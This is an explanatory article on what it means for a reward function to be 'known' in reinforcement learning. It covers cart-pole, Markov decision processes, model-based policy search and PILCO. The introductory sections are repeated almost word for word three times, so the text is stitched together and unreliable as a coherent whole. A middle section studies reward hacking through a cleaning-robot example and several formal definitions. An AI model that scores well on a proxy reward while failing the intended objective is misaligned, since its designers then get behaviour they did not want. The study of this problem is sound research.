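# The known-reward assumption in reinforcement learning and how it is relaxed

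## What it means for a reward function to be known

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a numerical score called the reward. Methods differ in how much information about the reward they need. Some use only the numbers that arrive while the program acts. Others first learn a model of the program's surroundings and then search for good behavior inside it, and these usually assume that the programmer supplies the reward as a formula. Such a reward is called "known", but the word covers several situations, and how much the assumption limits where these methods can be used depends partly on which one is meant.

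### The decision problem

In a common teaching example, a cart on a track carries a hinged pole. The pole starts almost upright, and the task is to keep it from falling by pushing the cart left or right. The details here follow *Cart Pole* from Gymnasium, a software library of test problems for reinforcement learning.

The agent is the program that chooses the pushes. The state describes the situation at one moment, here with four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent has two actions, pushing left or pushing right with a fixed force. The dynamics are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, here the physics of the cart and pole. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every time step. An attempt, or episode, ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track,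 or 500 steps have passed, so the best possible score is 500.

The standard mathematical form of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of five parts:

$$(S,\ A,\ p,\ r,\ \gamma)$$

$S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. The dynamics $p(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $r(s, a)$ assigns a number to each state and action, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Many authors add a distribution of starting states; in Gymnasium's version, each of the four numbers starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The cart satisfies this because its state includes the two velocities. Position and angle alone would not be enough, since a pole leaning 3 degrees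 may be falling or rising.

A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow,

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

and the aim of learning is a policy whose expected return, $J(\pi)$, is as high as possible. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the example of a reward of 1 at every step forever, which adds up to 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

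The discount factor can also change what a reward function expresses. Gymnasium offers a second reward for the same task: 0 on every ordinary step and −1 on the step where the attempt fails. Without discounting, every policy that eventually drops the pole scores −1, however long it lasts. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a drop at step 10 scores about −0.91 and a drop at step 200 about −0.14, so lasting longer is better again. The physics of the cart doesn't determine which of the two rewards to use. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) write in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the environment fixes the states, actions and transitions between states, while the task designer has to craft the reward.

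### Four conditions behind one word

An algorithm can stand in at least four different relations to its reward function.

- (a) It holds a formula of a special form, which it can average exactly over a whole spread of predicted states, and differentiate.
- (b) It holds some formula or piece of code that returns a reward for any state, real or imagined, with no guarantee about the formula's shape.
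- (c) It receives sampled reward only: a number for each state it actually visits.
- (d) It receives no reward signal at all.

The reward is known, in the strict sense, under (a) and (b).

Condition (a) matters to methods that plan with calculus. Suppose a model predicts the pole's angle as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, and the designer penalizes the square of the angle. The expected penalty is then exactly $\mu^2 + s^2$. Its slope with respect to the mean is $2\mu$, which gives an optimizer the direction to shift the prediction. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, choose their cost function (a cost is a negative reward) so that this kind of calculation is possible, and name polynomials and mixtures of Gaussian curves as suitable forms. Their method, PILCO, learns a controller from very little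 time on the robot.

Gymnasium's rule for the cart, written as a function of the state, is 1 inside the limits and 0 once the attempt is over, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the edge, where it jumps. Code can evaluate it with two comparisons, which satisfies (b), but the slope at any single predicted state gives an optimizer no direction for improvement. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020) instead used a smooth Gaussian reward around a goal state when it ran PILCO on cart-pole tasks.

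## What it means for a reward function to be known

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a running numerical score, called the reward. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. Every method needs a reward, but methods differ in how much information about it they require. Some need only the reward values that the program receives as it acts. Others first learn a model of the program's surroundings and then use it to search for good behavior, and these usually assume that the programmer supplies the reward as a formula. How much that assumption limits their use depends partly on what "known" means, and the word covers several situations.

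### The decision problem

A common teaching example is a pole hinged to a cart on a track. The pole starts almost upright, and the task is to keep it up by pushing the cart left or right. The details here follow *Cart Pole* from Gymnasium, a software library of test problems for reinforcement learning.

The agent is the program that chooses the pushes. The state describes the situation at one moment with four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent has two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. The dynamics are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state, which here is the physics of the cart and pole. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every time step. An attempt, or episode, ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track, or 500 steps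 have passed, so the highest possible total reward is 500.

The standard mathematical form of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

$$(S,\ A,\ p,\ r,\ \gamma)$$

$S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. The dynamics $p(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $r(s, a)$ assigns a number to each state and action, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Many definitions also include a distribution of starting states; in Gymnasium's version, each of the four numbers starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The cart satisfies this because its state includes the two velocities. Position and angle alone would not be enough, since a pole leaning 3 degrees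 may be falling or on its way back up.

A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow,

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

and the aim of learning is a policy whose expected return, $J(\pi)$, is as high as possible. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the example of a constant reward of 1 at every step forever, which adds up to 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

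The discount factor can also change what a reward function expresses. Gymnasium offers a second reward for the same task: 0 on every ordinary step and −1 on the step where the attempt fails. Without discounting, every policy that drops the pole scores −1, whether it lasts ten steps or four hundred. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a drop at step 10 scores about −0.91 and a drop at step 200 about −0.14, so lasting longer is better again. The physics of the cart doesn't determine which of the two rewards to use. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) makes the general point that the environment fixes the states, actions and transitions, while the task designer has to craft the reward.

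### Four conditions behind one word

An algorithm can stand in at least four different relations to its reward function.

- (a) It holds a formula of a special form, which it can average exactly over a whole spread of predicted states, and differentiate.
- (b) It holds some formula or piece of code that returns a reward for any state, real or imagined, with no guarantee about the formula's shape.
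- (c) It receives sampled reward only: a number for each state it actually visits.
- (d) It receives no reward signal at all.

The reward is known, in the strict sense, under (a) and (b).

Condition (a) matters to methods that plan with calculus. Suppose a model predicts the pole's angle as a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, and the designer penalizes the square of the angle. The expected penalty is exactly $\mu^2 + s^2$. Its slope with respect to the mean is $2\mu$, which tells an optimizer which way to shift the prediction. In *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015) present PILCO, a method that learns a controller from very little time on the robot. They choose its cost function (a cost is a negative reward) so that the expected cost and its slope can be calculated exactly. Suitable cost functions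 include polynomials and mixtures of Gaussians.

Gymnasium's rule for the cart, written as a function of the state, is 1 inside the limits and 0 once the attempt is over, so its slope is zero everywhere except at the edge, where the reward jumps. Code can evaluate it with a few comparisons, so it clearly falls under (b), but its slope at any single predicted state doesn't help an optimizer. The cart-pole experiments with PILCO in *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020) use a smooth Gaussian function as the reward instead.

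The border between (b) and (c) often depends on how someone wrote the software. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, observe that artificial agents do not perceive rewards in nature. Somebody has to program the reward function, even for a robot in the real world, and then typically hides the code behind an interface that returns only the reward for the current situation. In such cases an engineer could move an algorithm from (c) to (b) by giving it the existing code. This seems right for simulators and most benchmark tasks, but it does not hold in the settings Santana describes, where a human expert watches the agent and supplies the positive and negative rewards directly, so there is no code to give.

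## What it means for a reward function to be known

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a running numerical score, called the reward. Engineers have used it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. Some methods need only the reward values the program receives as it acts. Others first learn a model of the program's surroundings and then search for good behavior within that model, and these usually assume that the programmer supplies the reward as a formula. How much this assumption limits where the methods can be used depends partly on what "known" means, and the word covers several different situations.

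### The decision problem

A common teaching example is a cart that carries a hinged pole along a track. The pole starts almost upright, and the task is to keep it up by pushing the cart left or right. The details here follow *Cart Pole* from Gymnasium, a software library of test problems for reinforcement learning.

The agent is the program that chooses the pushes. The state describes the situation at one moment, here with four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent has two possible actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. The dynamics are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and action, which here is the physics of the cart and pole. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every time step. An attempt, or episode, ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4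 units from the middle of the track, or after 500 steps, so the highest possible total reward is 500.

The standard mathematical form of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which has five parts:

$$(S,\ A,\ p,\ r,\ \gamma)$$

$S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. The dynamics $p(s' \mid s, a)$ give the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The reward function $r(s, a)$ assigns a number to each state-action pair, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Many definitions also include a distribution of starting states; for the cart, each of the four numbers starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The cart satisfies this because its state includes the two velocities. Position and angle alone would not be enough,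 since a pole leaning 3 degrees may be falling or on its way back up.

A policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow,

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

and the aim of learning is a policy whose expected return, $J(\pi)$, is as high as possible. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the example of a reward of 1 at every step forever, which adds up to 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

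The discount factor can also change what a reward function expresses. Gymnasium offers a second reward for the same task: 0 on every ordinary step and −1 on the step where the attempt fails. Without discounting, every policy that drops the pole scores −1, whether it lasts ten steps or four hundred. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a drop at step 10 scores about −0.91 and a drop at step 200 about −0.14, so lasting longer is better again. The physics of the cart doesn't determine which of the two rewards to use. More generally, Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the environment fixes the states, actions and transitions, while the task designer has to craft the reward.

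### Four conditions behind one word

An algorithm can stand in at least four different relations to its reward function.

- (a) It holds a formula of a special form, which it can average exactly over a whole spread of predicted states, and differentiate.
- (b) It holds some formula or piece of code that returns a reward for any state, real or imagined, with no guarantee about the formula's shape.
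- (c) It receives sampled reward only: a number for each state it actually visits.
- (d) It receives no reward signal at all.

The reward is known, in the strict sense, under (a) and (b).

Condition (a) matters to methods that plan with calculus. Suppose a model predicts the pole's angle as a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $s^2$, and the designer penalizes the square of the angle. The expected penalty is exactly $\mu^2 + s^2$. Its slope with respect to the mean is $2\mu$, which gives an optimizer the direction in which to shift the prediction. *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control* (Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen, 2015) presents PILCO, a method that learns a controller from very little time on the robot. Its cost function (a cost is a negative reward) is chosen so that the expected cost and its slope can be calculated exactly. Suitable forms include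 polynomials and mixtures of Gaussian curves.

The default rule for the cart gives a reward of 1 inside the limits and 0 once the attempt is over, so the reward's slope is zero everywhere except at the edge, where the reward jumps. Code can evaluate the rule with a few comparisons, so it clearly falls under (b), but the slope at any single predicted state doesn't help an optimizer. *Pathwise Conditioning of Gaussian Processes* (2020) instead uses a smooth Gaussian function as the reward in its cart-pole experiments with PILCO.

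Whether an algorithm falls under (b) or (c) often depends on how someone wrote the software. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, observe that somebody has to program the reward function, even for a robot in the real world, and then typically hides the code behind an interface that returns only the reward for the current situation. In such cases an engineer could move an algorithm from (c) to (b) by giving it access to that code. This seems right for simulators and most benchmark tasks, but Santana describes settings in which a human expert watches the agent and supplies the positive and negative rewards directly, so there is no code to hand over.

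Under condition (d), even those numbers are missing. The decision process has states, actions and dynamics but no reward function. Yu and colleagues note that research environments usually come with a defined reward, whereas in many real applications it is absent or hard to specify. Someone then has to construct a reward function from other evidence, such as demonstrations of the task (inverse reinforcement learning) or judgments about which of two behaviors is better (preference learning).

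### Why planning in a model takes more than samples

Model-free methods learn from real experience without building a model of the dynamics, and condition (c) is enough for them. Q-learning is a simple case. It keeps a table of estimates $q(s,a)$, each a guess at the return that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts as well as possible afterwards. After each real step, which yields a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, it adjusts one entry:

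$$q(s,a) \leftarrow q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} q(s',a') - q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. The only reward in the update is the one received on the step just taken, so the algorithm never needs the reward that another state would have given. The table converges to the optimal values in the limit, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

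Some methods need even less information about the reward. In the simplest form of direct policy search, the algorithm runs a policy several times, averages the total returns, and passes that average to an optimizer, which proposes new policy parameters. The drawback is that this takes many trials. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and colleagues, 2018) cites a robot-grasping project that collected about 800,000 grasps over two months, on 6 to 14 robot arms running in parallel. The survey itself focuses on learning within a few minutes or a few trials, and model-based policy search is one of the main ways to do this.

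Model-based policy search moves most of the trial and error into a computer. The algorithm records some real states and actions and fits a dynamics model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It then takes a policy with parameters $\theta$, lets it act inside the model for $T$ steps, and adds up the reward along the predicted path:

$$\hat J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(\hat x_t, u_t, \hat x_{t+1})\right]$$

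In this formula, $u_t$ is the action at step $t$, and the hats mark predictions. The algorithm changes $\theta$ to raise the total, runs the improved policy on the real system, adds the new data and repeats.

The difficulty sits in the term $r(\hat x_t, u_t, \hat x_{t+1})$. Suppose that in every real trial so far the pole fell within thirty steps, close to the middle of the track. A new policy, tested in the model, takes the cart 1.5 units to the right with the pole leaning 4 degrees. No real trial has been there, so no recorded reward exists for that state. Under (b) the algorithm evaluates the formula and gets 1. Under (a) it can also average over its uncertainty about where the cart will be and compute which way to adjust the policy. Under (c) it has only the recorded numbers, and it must fit a reward model to them and rely on that model's predictions in places the data do not cover. (A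 planner that only replays transitions it has already seen can avoid this by storing each reward beside its transition, but it gives up the ability to evaluate anything new.)

Such a fit can go wrong in the cart example. Gymnasium's default reward is 1 on every step, including the step on which the pole falls, so a reward model fitted to sampled rewards would predict 1 even for a pole lying flat. Good policies differ from bad ones in how long the episode lasts, so the planner would also need to learn or be told the stopping rule.

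Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues write that in model-based policy search, "most algorithms assume a known reward function." The others usually fit the reward with the same technique they use for the dynamics. The strength of the assumption varies between algorithms. PILCO requires the known reward to also be differentiable. Black-DROPS, a later method that scores policies by sampling paths through the model, lets users easily change the reward function.

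### Known is not the same as correct

All four conditions describe what the algorithm has. They do not establish whether the reward matches the intended objective, which is what the designer wants from the agent, whether or not anyone has written it down. The reward that the agent optimizes is called a proxy reward because it stands in for that objective.

Suppose the cart's owner wants the pole still and the cart in the middle of the track. Under the default rule, a policy that rocks the pole between 11 degrees left and 11 degrees right for 500 steps earns 500 points, the same as a policy that holds everything motionless. This reward function can be known perfectly and still not distinguish the two policies. A smooth reward centered on the goal state would distinguish them, but it would penalize harmless movement if the owner cared only that the pole stays up. Condition (a) also gives designers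 a reason to pick a formula for its convenience.

Reward hacking is scoring high on the proxy reward while doing badly on the intended objective. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a cleaning robot and three rooms. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each, but the robot's proxy reward counts only the attic. A robot that cleans the bedroom and kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the owner's true scale. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, its proxy score rises to 1 and its true score falls to 1. Giving the robot's algorithm the exact proxy reward function does not prevent this loss.

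Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward hackable when they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Training on a hackable proxy can still turn out well. In the example, it might produce a robot that cleans all three rooms, since that robot also gets the full proxy score. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking by its outcome. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, such as typical human driving, and says that hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as the less strict of the two definitions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) looks for any single state and action where the proxy greatly overestimates the true reward, which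 would count even an error that the agent never reaches. The comparison with a base policy seems the most useful for judging working systems, since it provides a measurable standard for poor performance.

### Five positions and three questions

People who work on these problems take five broad positions on the known-reward assumption. Some consider it a minor restriction, because an engineer who can pose a control task can usually write down its reward. Others argue that algorithms can do without it by sampling rewards or fitting a reward model to the samples. Supporters of formal specification would keep the reward known but derive it from a written statement of the task or an automatic check of the result, such as a unit test. Supporters of inverse reinforcement learning would infer it from demonstrations, because people can often demonstrate a task even when they cannot write down its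 reward. Supporters of preference learning would fit it to people's judgments, since a person may recognize the better of two behaviors without being able to perform or define either.

The disagreement is about whether designers can write a reward function that expresses what they intend, whether learned rewards still track the intended objective once an agent optimizes hard against them, and which kinds of reward working systems use.

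## The view that a known reward costs little

Many control engineers hardly regard a known reward as an assumption. An engineer who wants a cart to balance a pole has chosen that goal before learning starts, but usually lacks an accurate model of how the cart and pole will respond to each push. On this view, the dynamics are the main unknown, and a reward supplied as a formula is an advantage because it adds no estimation error and the engineer can change it without collecting new data.

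### The engineer chooses the goal

The view has its roots in optimal control, the branch of engineering that computes the best inputs for a system whose equations are known. Control engineers usually work with costs. According to *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), reinforcement learning researchers maximize reward along a path, while control engineers most often try to reach a target state, where the cost is zero. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) proves that the two problems are equivalent for any objective that is linear in the step-by-step costs, which includes total, discounted and average cost. It still prefers the control approach, arguing that thinking in terms of biological reward leads people to invent functions that "motivate" a robot to act in ways they have already imagined. An engineer who starts from a target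 seems to have less of the objective to invent.

The standard example is the linear quadratic regulator. In its simplest form the state is one number $x$, such as a distance from the target, and the control is one number $u$. The next state and the cost of each step are

$$x' = a x + b u + w, \qquad \text{cost} = q x^2 + \lambda u^2,$$

where $w$ is random noise. The numbers $a$ and $b$ describe the machine. The weights $q$ and $\lambda$ describe how much the engineer minds being off target compared with spending effort, so no experiment on the machine could reveal them. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) studies this problem and assumes that $a$ and $b$ are unknown while every other parameter is known. *Linear Dynamics meets Linear MDPs* (2025) draws the line elsewhere. There the engineer also knows the system's own equations, and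 only the probabilities of an outside influence are unknown. The cost weights are again given.

A one-step example shows the benefit of measuring the dynamics separately from choosing the reward. Suppose experiments have established that $a$ and $b$ are both 1, and the controller minimizes $q(x+u)^2 + \lambda u^2$. The best control is $u = -\frac{q}{q+\lambda}\,x$. With $q = \lambda = 1$, the controller removes half of the error in a step. If effort turns out to matter less and the engineer lowers $\lambda$ to 0.1, the controller removes about 91%. The measurements of $a$ and $b$ remain valid, so nobody has to run the machine again.

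Recht (2018) states this view particularly directly in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, which defines reinforcement learning as optimal control with unknown dynamics. Recht notes that some researchers also treat the reward as unknown, but writes that for the survey's purposes "it makes no difference whether R is known or unknown." What matters to Recht is that standard optimization methods cannot solve the problem without the dynamics. The remark about $R$ concerns the survey's scope and probably should not carry too much weight. Recht's own model-based method fits a dynamics model and then maximizes the sum of $R(x,u)$ along the predicted paths, which requires a value of $R$ at states nobody has visited.

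### How much error a formula avoids

Suppose the planner has a perfect dynamics model. If it also has the exact reward formula, it predicts every policy's return exactly. If it uses a fitted reward that may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ per step, its predicted return over $T$ steps may be wrong by up to $T\varepsilon$. In the 500-step cart task, an error of 0.05 per step could total 25 points out of 500.

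Some work suggests that giving up the formula would not be very difficult either. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) notes that research on model learning commonly ignored the reward function or assumed it was given. The paper acknowledges that learning the reward is "relatively straightforward" once an accurate dynamics model is available, but it focuses on flawed models, which can lead a planner to states where the right reward is unclear.

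*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) assumes in its main proofs that the reward and a separate safety cost are known, "for simplicity in presentation." An appendix drops this assumption. There, the algorithm fits models of both functions alongside the dynamics, tracks the uncertainty of each fit, and adjusts the planned reward and cost accordingly. The method still achieves sublinear regret, which means that the total reward lost while learning grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss shrinks toward zero. The extension requires the reward and cost to satisfy a regularity condition like the one the proofs already place on the dynamics. Such conditions usually describe smooth functions, so a reward that jumps, like the default rule for the cart, would fit them badly.

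### PILCO, step by step

PILCO shows how much a method can achieve with a known reward, and also how much it can require that reward to specify. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) designed it to work without demonstrations or equations of motion, but the designer still supplies a cost function that contains information about the target state.

PILCO follows the usual loop of model-based policy search, starting from random policy parameters and random controls. It differs in how it improves the policy inside the dynamics model. It predicts a probability distribution for the state at each future step, computes the expected cost at each step, and sums these costs. It then computes how the total would change with each policy parameter and adjusts the parameters until the total stops falling.

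The dynamics model is a Gaussian process. Where ordinary curve fitting produces one curve, a Gaussian process gives a mean prediction and a variance at every input. The inputs here are states and actions, and the output is the change in the state over one time step. For a new input, the predicted change has

$$\text{mean} = k_*^\top (K + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \text{variance} = k_{**} - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1} k_* .$$

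The vector $y$ lists the changes recorded so far, and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the noise variance. The matrix $K$ measures how similar the recorded inputs are to each other, and $k_*$ measures how similar the new input is to each of them. The model's variance before it has any data is $k_{**}$. Similarity falls with distance along a bell curve. Far from all the data, $k_*$ is close to zero, so the model predicts no change on average, with its full initial variance.

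The variance matters because many dynamics are compatible with a few seconds of data. If a model represents only one of them, its predictions include no uncertainty, even in regions where it has no data. Deisenroth and Rasmussen call this problem model bias, and PILCO reduces it by averaging over the plausible dynamics.

Predicting more than one step ahead is harder, because the input to the second prediction is itself uncertain. A bell curve passed through a curved function generally comes out as some other shape, and the exact distribution has no convenient formula. PILCO uses moment matching: it calculates the exact mean and variance of the output and replaces the true distribution with the Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. For a state with one dimension, with $\Delta$ the predicted change, the update is

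$$\mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \mu_\Delta, \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + v_\Delta + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(x_{t-1}, \Delta).$$

The algorithm repeats this to the end of the planning horizon. The approximation can be poor early in learning, when the possible paths of a double pendulum split into groups that a single Gaussian fits badly. Deisenroth and colleagues found that the policy search later led to controllers that keep the paths together, where a Gaussian fits well. They also tried a method that needs less computation, which treats the model as a straight line around the mean prediction. It solved a simulated cart-pole task in about 83% of test runs, compared with about 95% for moment matching.

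The cost function enters once the algorithm has predicted the states. To score a policy, it needs

$$\mathbb{E}[c(x_t)] = \int c(x)\,\mathcal{N}(x \mid \mu_t, \Sigma_t)\,dx,$$

the average of the cost over the predicted bell curve, where $\Sigma_t$ generalizes the variance to several dimensions. PILCO's restriction on the cost comes from this integral, which must have an exact solution, as it does for polynomials and for the bell-shaped cost that Deisenroth and Rasmussen use. For many rules that an engineer could program in a line or two, it has none.

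The adjustments to the policy depend on the same property. The policy parameters $\theta$ affect the predicted mean and variance, and these affect the expected cost, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[c(x_t)]}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[c(x_t)]}{\partial \mu_t}\frac{d\mu_t}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[c(x_t)]}{\partial \Sigma_t}\frac{d\Sigma_t}{d\theta}.$$

Deisenroth and Rasmussen chose the policy, the Gaussian process and the cost so that every factor has a formula. Gradient estimates from sampled trials become noisier as the number of parameters grows, and Deisenroth and colleagues put the practical limit for search by sampled trajectories at a few tens of parameters. With these formulas, PILCO tuned as many as 1,816 parameters.

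### The saturating cost

The cost that Deisenroth and Rasmussen use is

$$c(x) = 1 - \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x_{\text{target}}\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

It is 0 at the target and levels off at 1 far away, and $\sigma$ sets how wide the low-cost region is. It is a smoothed version of a rule that charges 0 inside a target area and 1 outside it. (The 2015 journal article divides by $2\sigma^2$, so widths in the two papers are not directly comparable.)

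In one dimension the integral is short enough to write out. If the predicted state has a mean at distance $d$ from the target and a variance $v$, the expected cost is

$$1 - \left(1 + \frac{2v}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1/2} \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{\sigma^2 + 2v}\right).$$

The table sets $\sigma$ to 0.5 and compares this cost with the quadratic cost of classical control, whose expected value is $d^2 + v$.

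| Mean distance from target, $d$ | Variance, $v$ | Expected saturating cost | Expected quadratic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.79 | 2.00 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

When the mean is far from the target, more uncertainty lowers the expected saturating cost. A narrow prediction at distance 1 almost guarantees a cost near 1. A wide prediction puts some probability close to the target, and the probability it puts further away adds almost nothing to the expected cost, because the cost cannot exceed 1. When the mean is on the target, extra spread only moves probability to where the cost is higher. Differentiating the formula shows that more variance lowers the expected cost as long as $v < d^2 - \sigma^2/2$. At distance 1, the expected cost is lowest at a variance of 0.875. Within about 0.35 of the target, any added variance raises it.

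This lets PILCO explore without a separate exploration bonus. Early on, most of the predicted variance comes from uncertainty about the dynamics, so minimizing the expected cost favors policies that take the machine into poorly modeled regions, and the next real trial supplies data about them. Near the target, the same objective favors paths that the model predicts with confidence. A quadratic cost would instead penalize uncertainty equally everywhere. Deisenroth and colleagues also avoid it because it tends to focus on the worst deviation along the predicted path, and because its gradients are less useful while predictions are still very uncertain.

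The cost function in PILCO defines the goal, and its shape also guides exploration. The engineer has to choose its width, $\sigma$, with both in mind, which takes some knowledge of the machine. For the simulated cart-pole, Deisenroth and colleagues used the length of the pendulum to set the width to 0.25 meters, so that the tip had to rise above horizontal before the cost dropped below its maximum. This requirement is modest, since anyone who has the pendulum can measure its length.

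### What PILCO achieved and where it can get stuck

The real cart-pole task was harder than the balancing problem in Gymnasium because the pole started hanging down, and the controller had to swing it up and then balance it in the middle of the track. PILCO learned this from 17.5 seconds of experience over a handful of trials. A simulated cart with a two-link pendulum took 20 to 30 trials, or 60 to 90 seconds. Engineers commonly design two controllers for that task, one for swinging up and one for balancing, but PILCO learned a single controller for both. A simulated unicycle, whose state consists of 12 numbers, took about 20 trials and 30 seconds of experience. The learned controller kept it upright in about 93% of 1,000 test runs, and some of the failures began from positions too extreme for the motors to correct.

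On the cart-pole task, Deisenroth and Rasmussen compared these times with those of seven earlier methods that also learned from scratch. PILCO needed at most a tenth as much interaction as any of them. Most of the earlier methods used similar cost functions, so a well-shaped cost alone does not explain the gap.

A later experiment with a robot arm is better evidence that stating the goal can be easy. The arm cost about $370, had no sensors for its own joint positions, and was so imprecise that a tap on the base made its hand swing about 2 centimeters. Deisenroth and colleagues had PILCO learn to stack foam blocks with it, using a depth camera to locate the block in the gripper. The cost function depended on the block's distance from its intended place on the tower, and a single noisy camera measurement set the target. Learning five controllers, one for each block, took 230 seconds of experience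 in total. The researchers report that for each of their hardware tasks, they had to choose only a type of controller and a cost function.

Deisenroth and Rasmussen also concede a weakness. If the low-cost region is narrow and the predicted states never come near it, the gradient is zero and the search gets stuck. In the one-dimensional example, the slope of the expected cost with respect to $d$ is

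$$\frac{2d}{\sigma^2 + 2v}\left(1 + \frac{2v}{\sigma^2}\right)^{-1/2} \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{\sigma^2 + 2v}\right).$$

At a distance of 3, the slope is about $7 \times 10^{-14}$ when the variance is 0.01, which gives an optimizer almost no guidance. When the variance is 1, the slope is about 0.016.

Accounting for uncertainty in the dynamics model therefore helps PILCO learn even when its cost function varies only near the target. Deisenroth and colleagues tested this by discarding the model's uncertainty and planning with its mean predictions alone. Success on the simulated cart-pole task fell from 94.52% to 0%. The random data from the first trial contained few states near the target, so the predictions never came close to it and the gradients vanished. With the uncertainty included, PILCO could solve the task even with a cost only a millionth of a meter wide, although Deisenroth and Rasmussen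 do not guarantee that it always learns with such a cost. Even an exactly known reward can be useless to a planner whose predictions never reach the states where that reward varies.

### Replacing the reward to suit the algorithm

In *SafePILCO*, Polymenakos, Rontsis and colleagues (2020) released a Python version of PILCO that adds safety constraints and keeps the requirement of a known reward. They point out that, unlike most reinforcement learning, it needs the reward as an analytic formula from the start. Most of their test tasks came with rewards of the wrong form, so they had to write their own formulas for training. For the standard benchmarks, they then measured success with the original reward.

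| Task | Original or simplest reward | Reward used for training |
|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 1 while the pole is within an angle limit | Bell curve centered on upright |
| Car climbing a hill | Small penalties, then a large reward at the top | Bell curve centered on the top |
| Swimming robot | Distance traveled in one direction | Proportional to velocity in that direction, with a light penalty for extreme joint angles |
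| Car crossing a junction | −1 per step until it has crossed, then +1 | Proportional to the car's position |
| Heating two rooms | Squared temperature error | Bell curve centered on the reference temperatures |

The swimming robot had an additional problem because its original reward depended on its position, which the algorithm did not observe. No formula over the observed state could reproduce that reward, but velocity was a good substitute. In the junction task, the simplest reward jumps at the moment of crossing, and SafePILCO cannot use a discontinuous reward directly.

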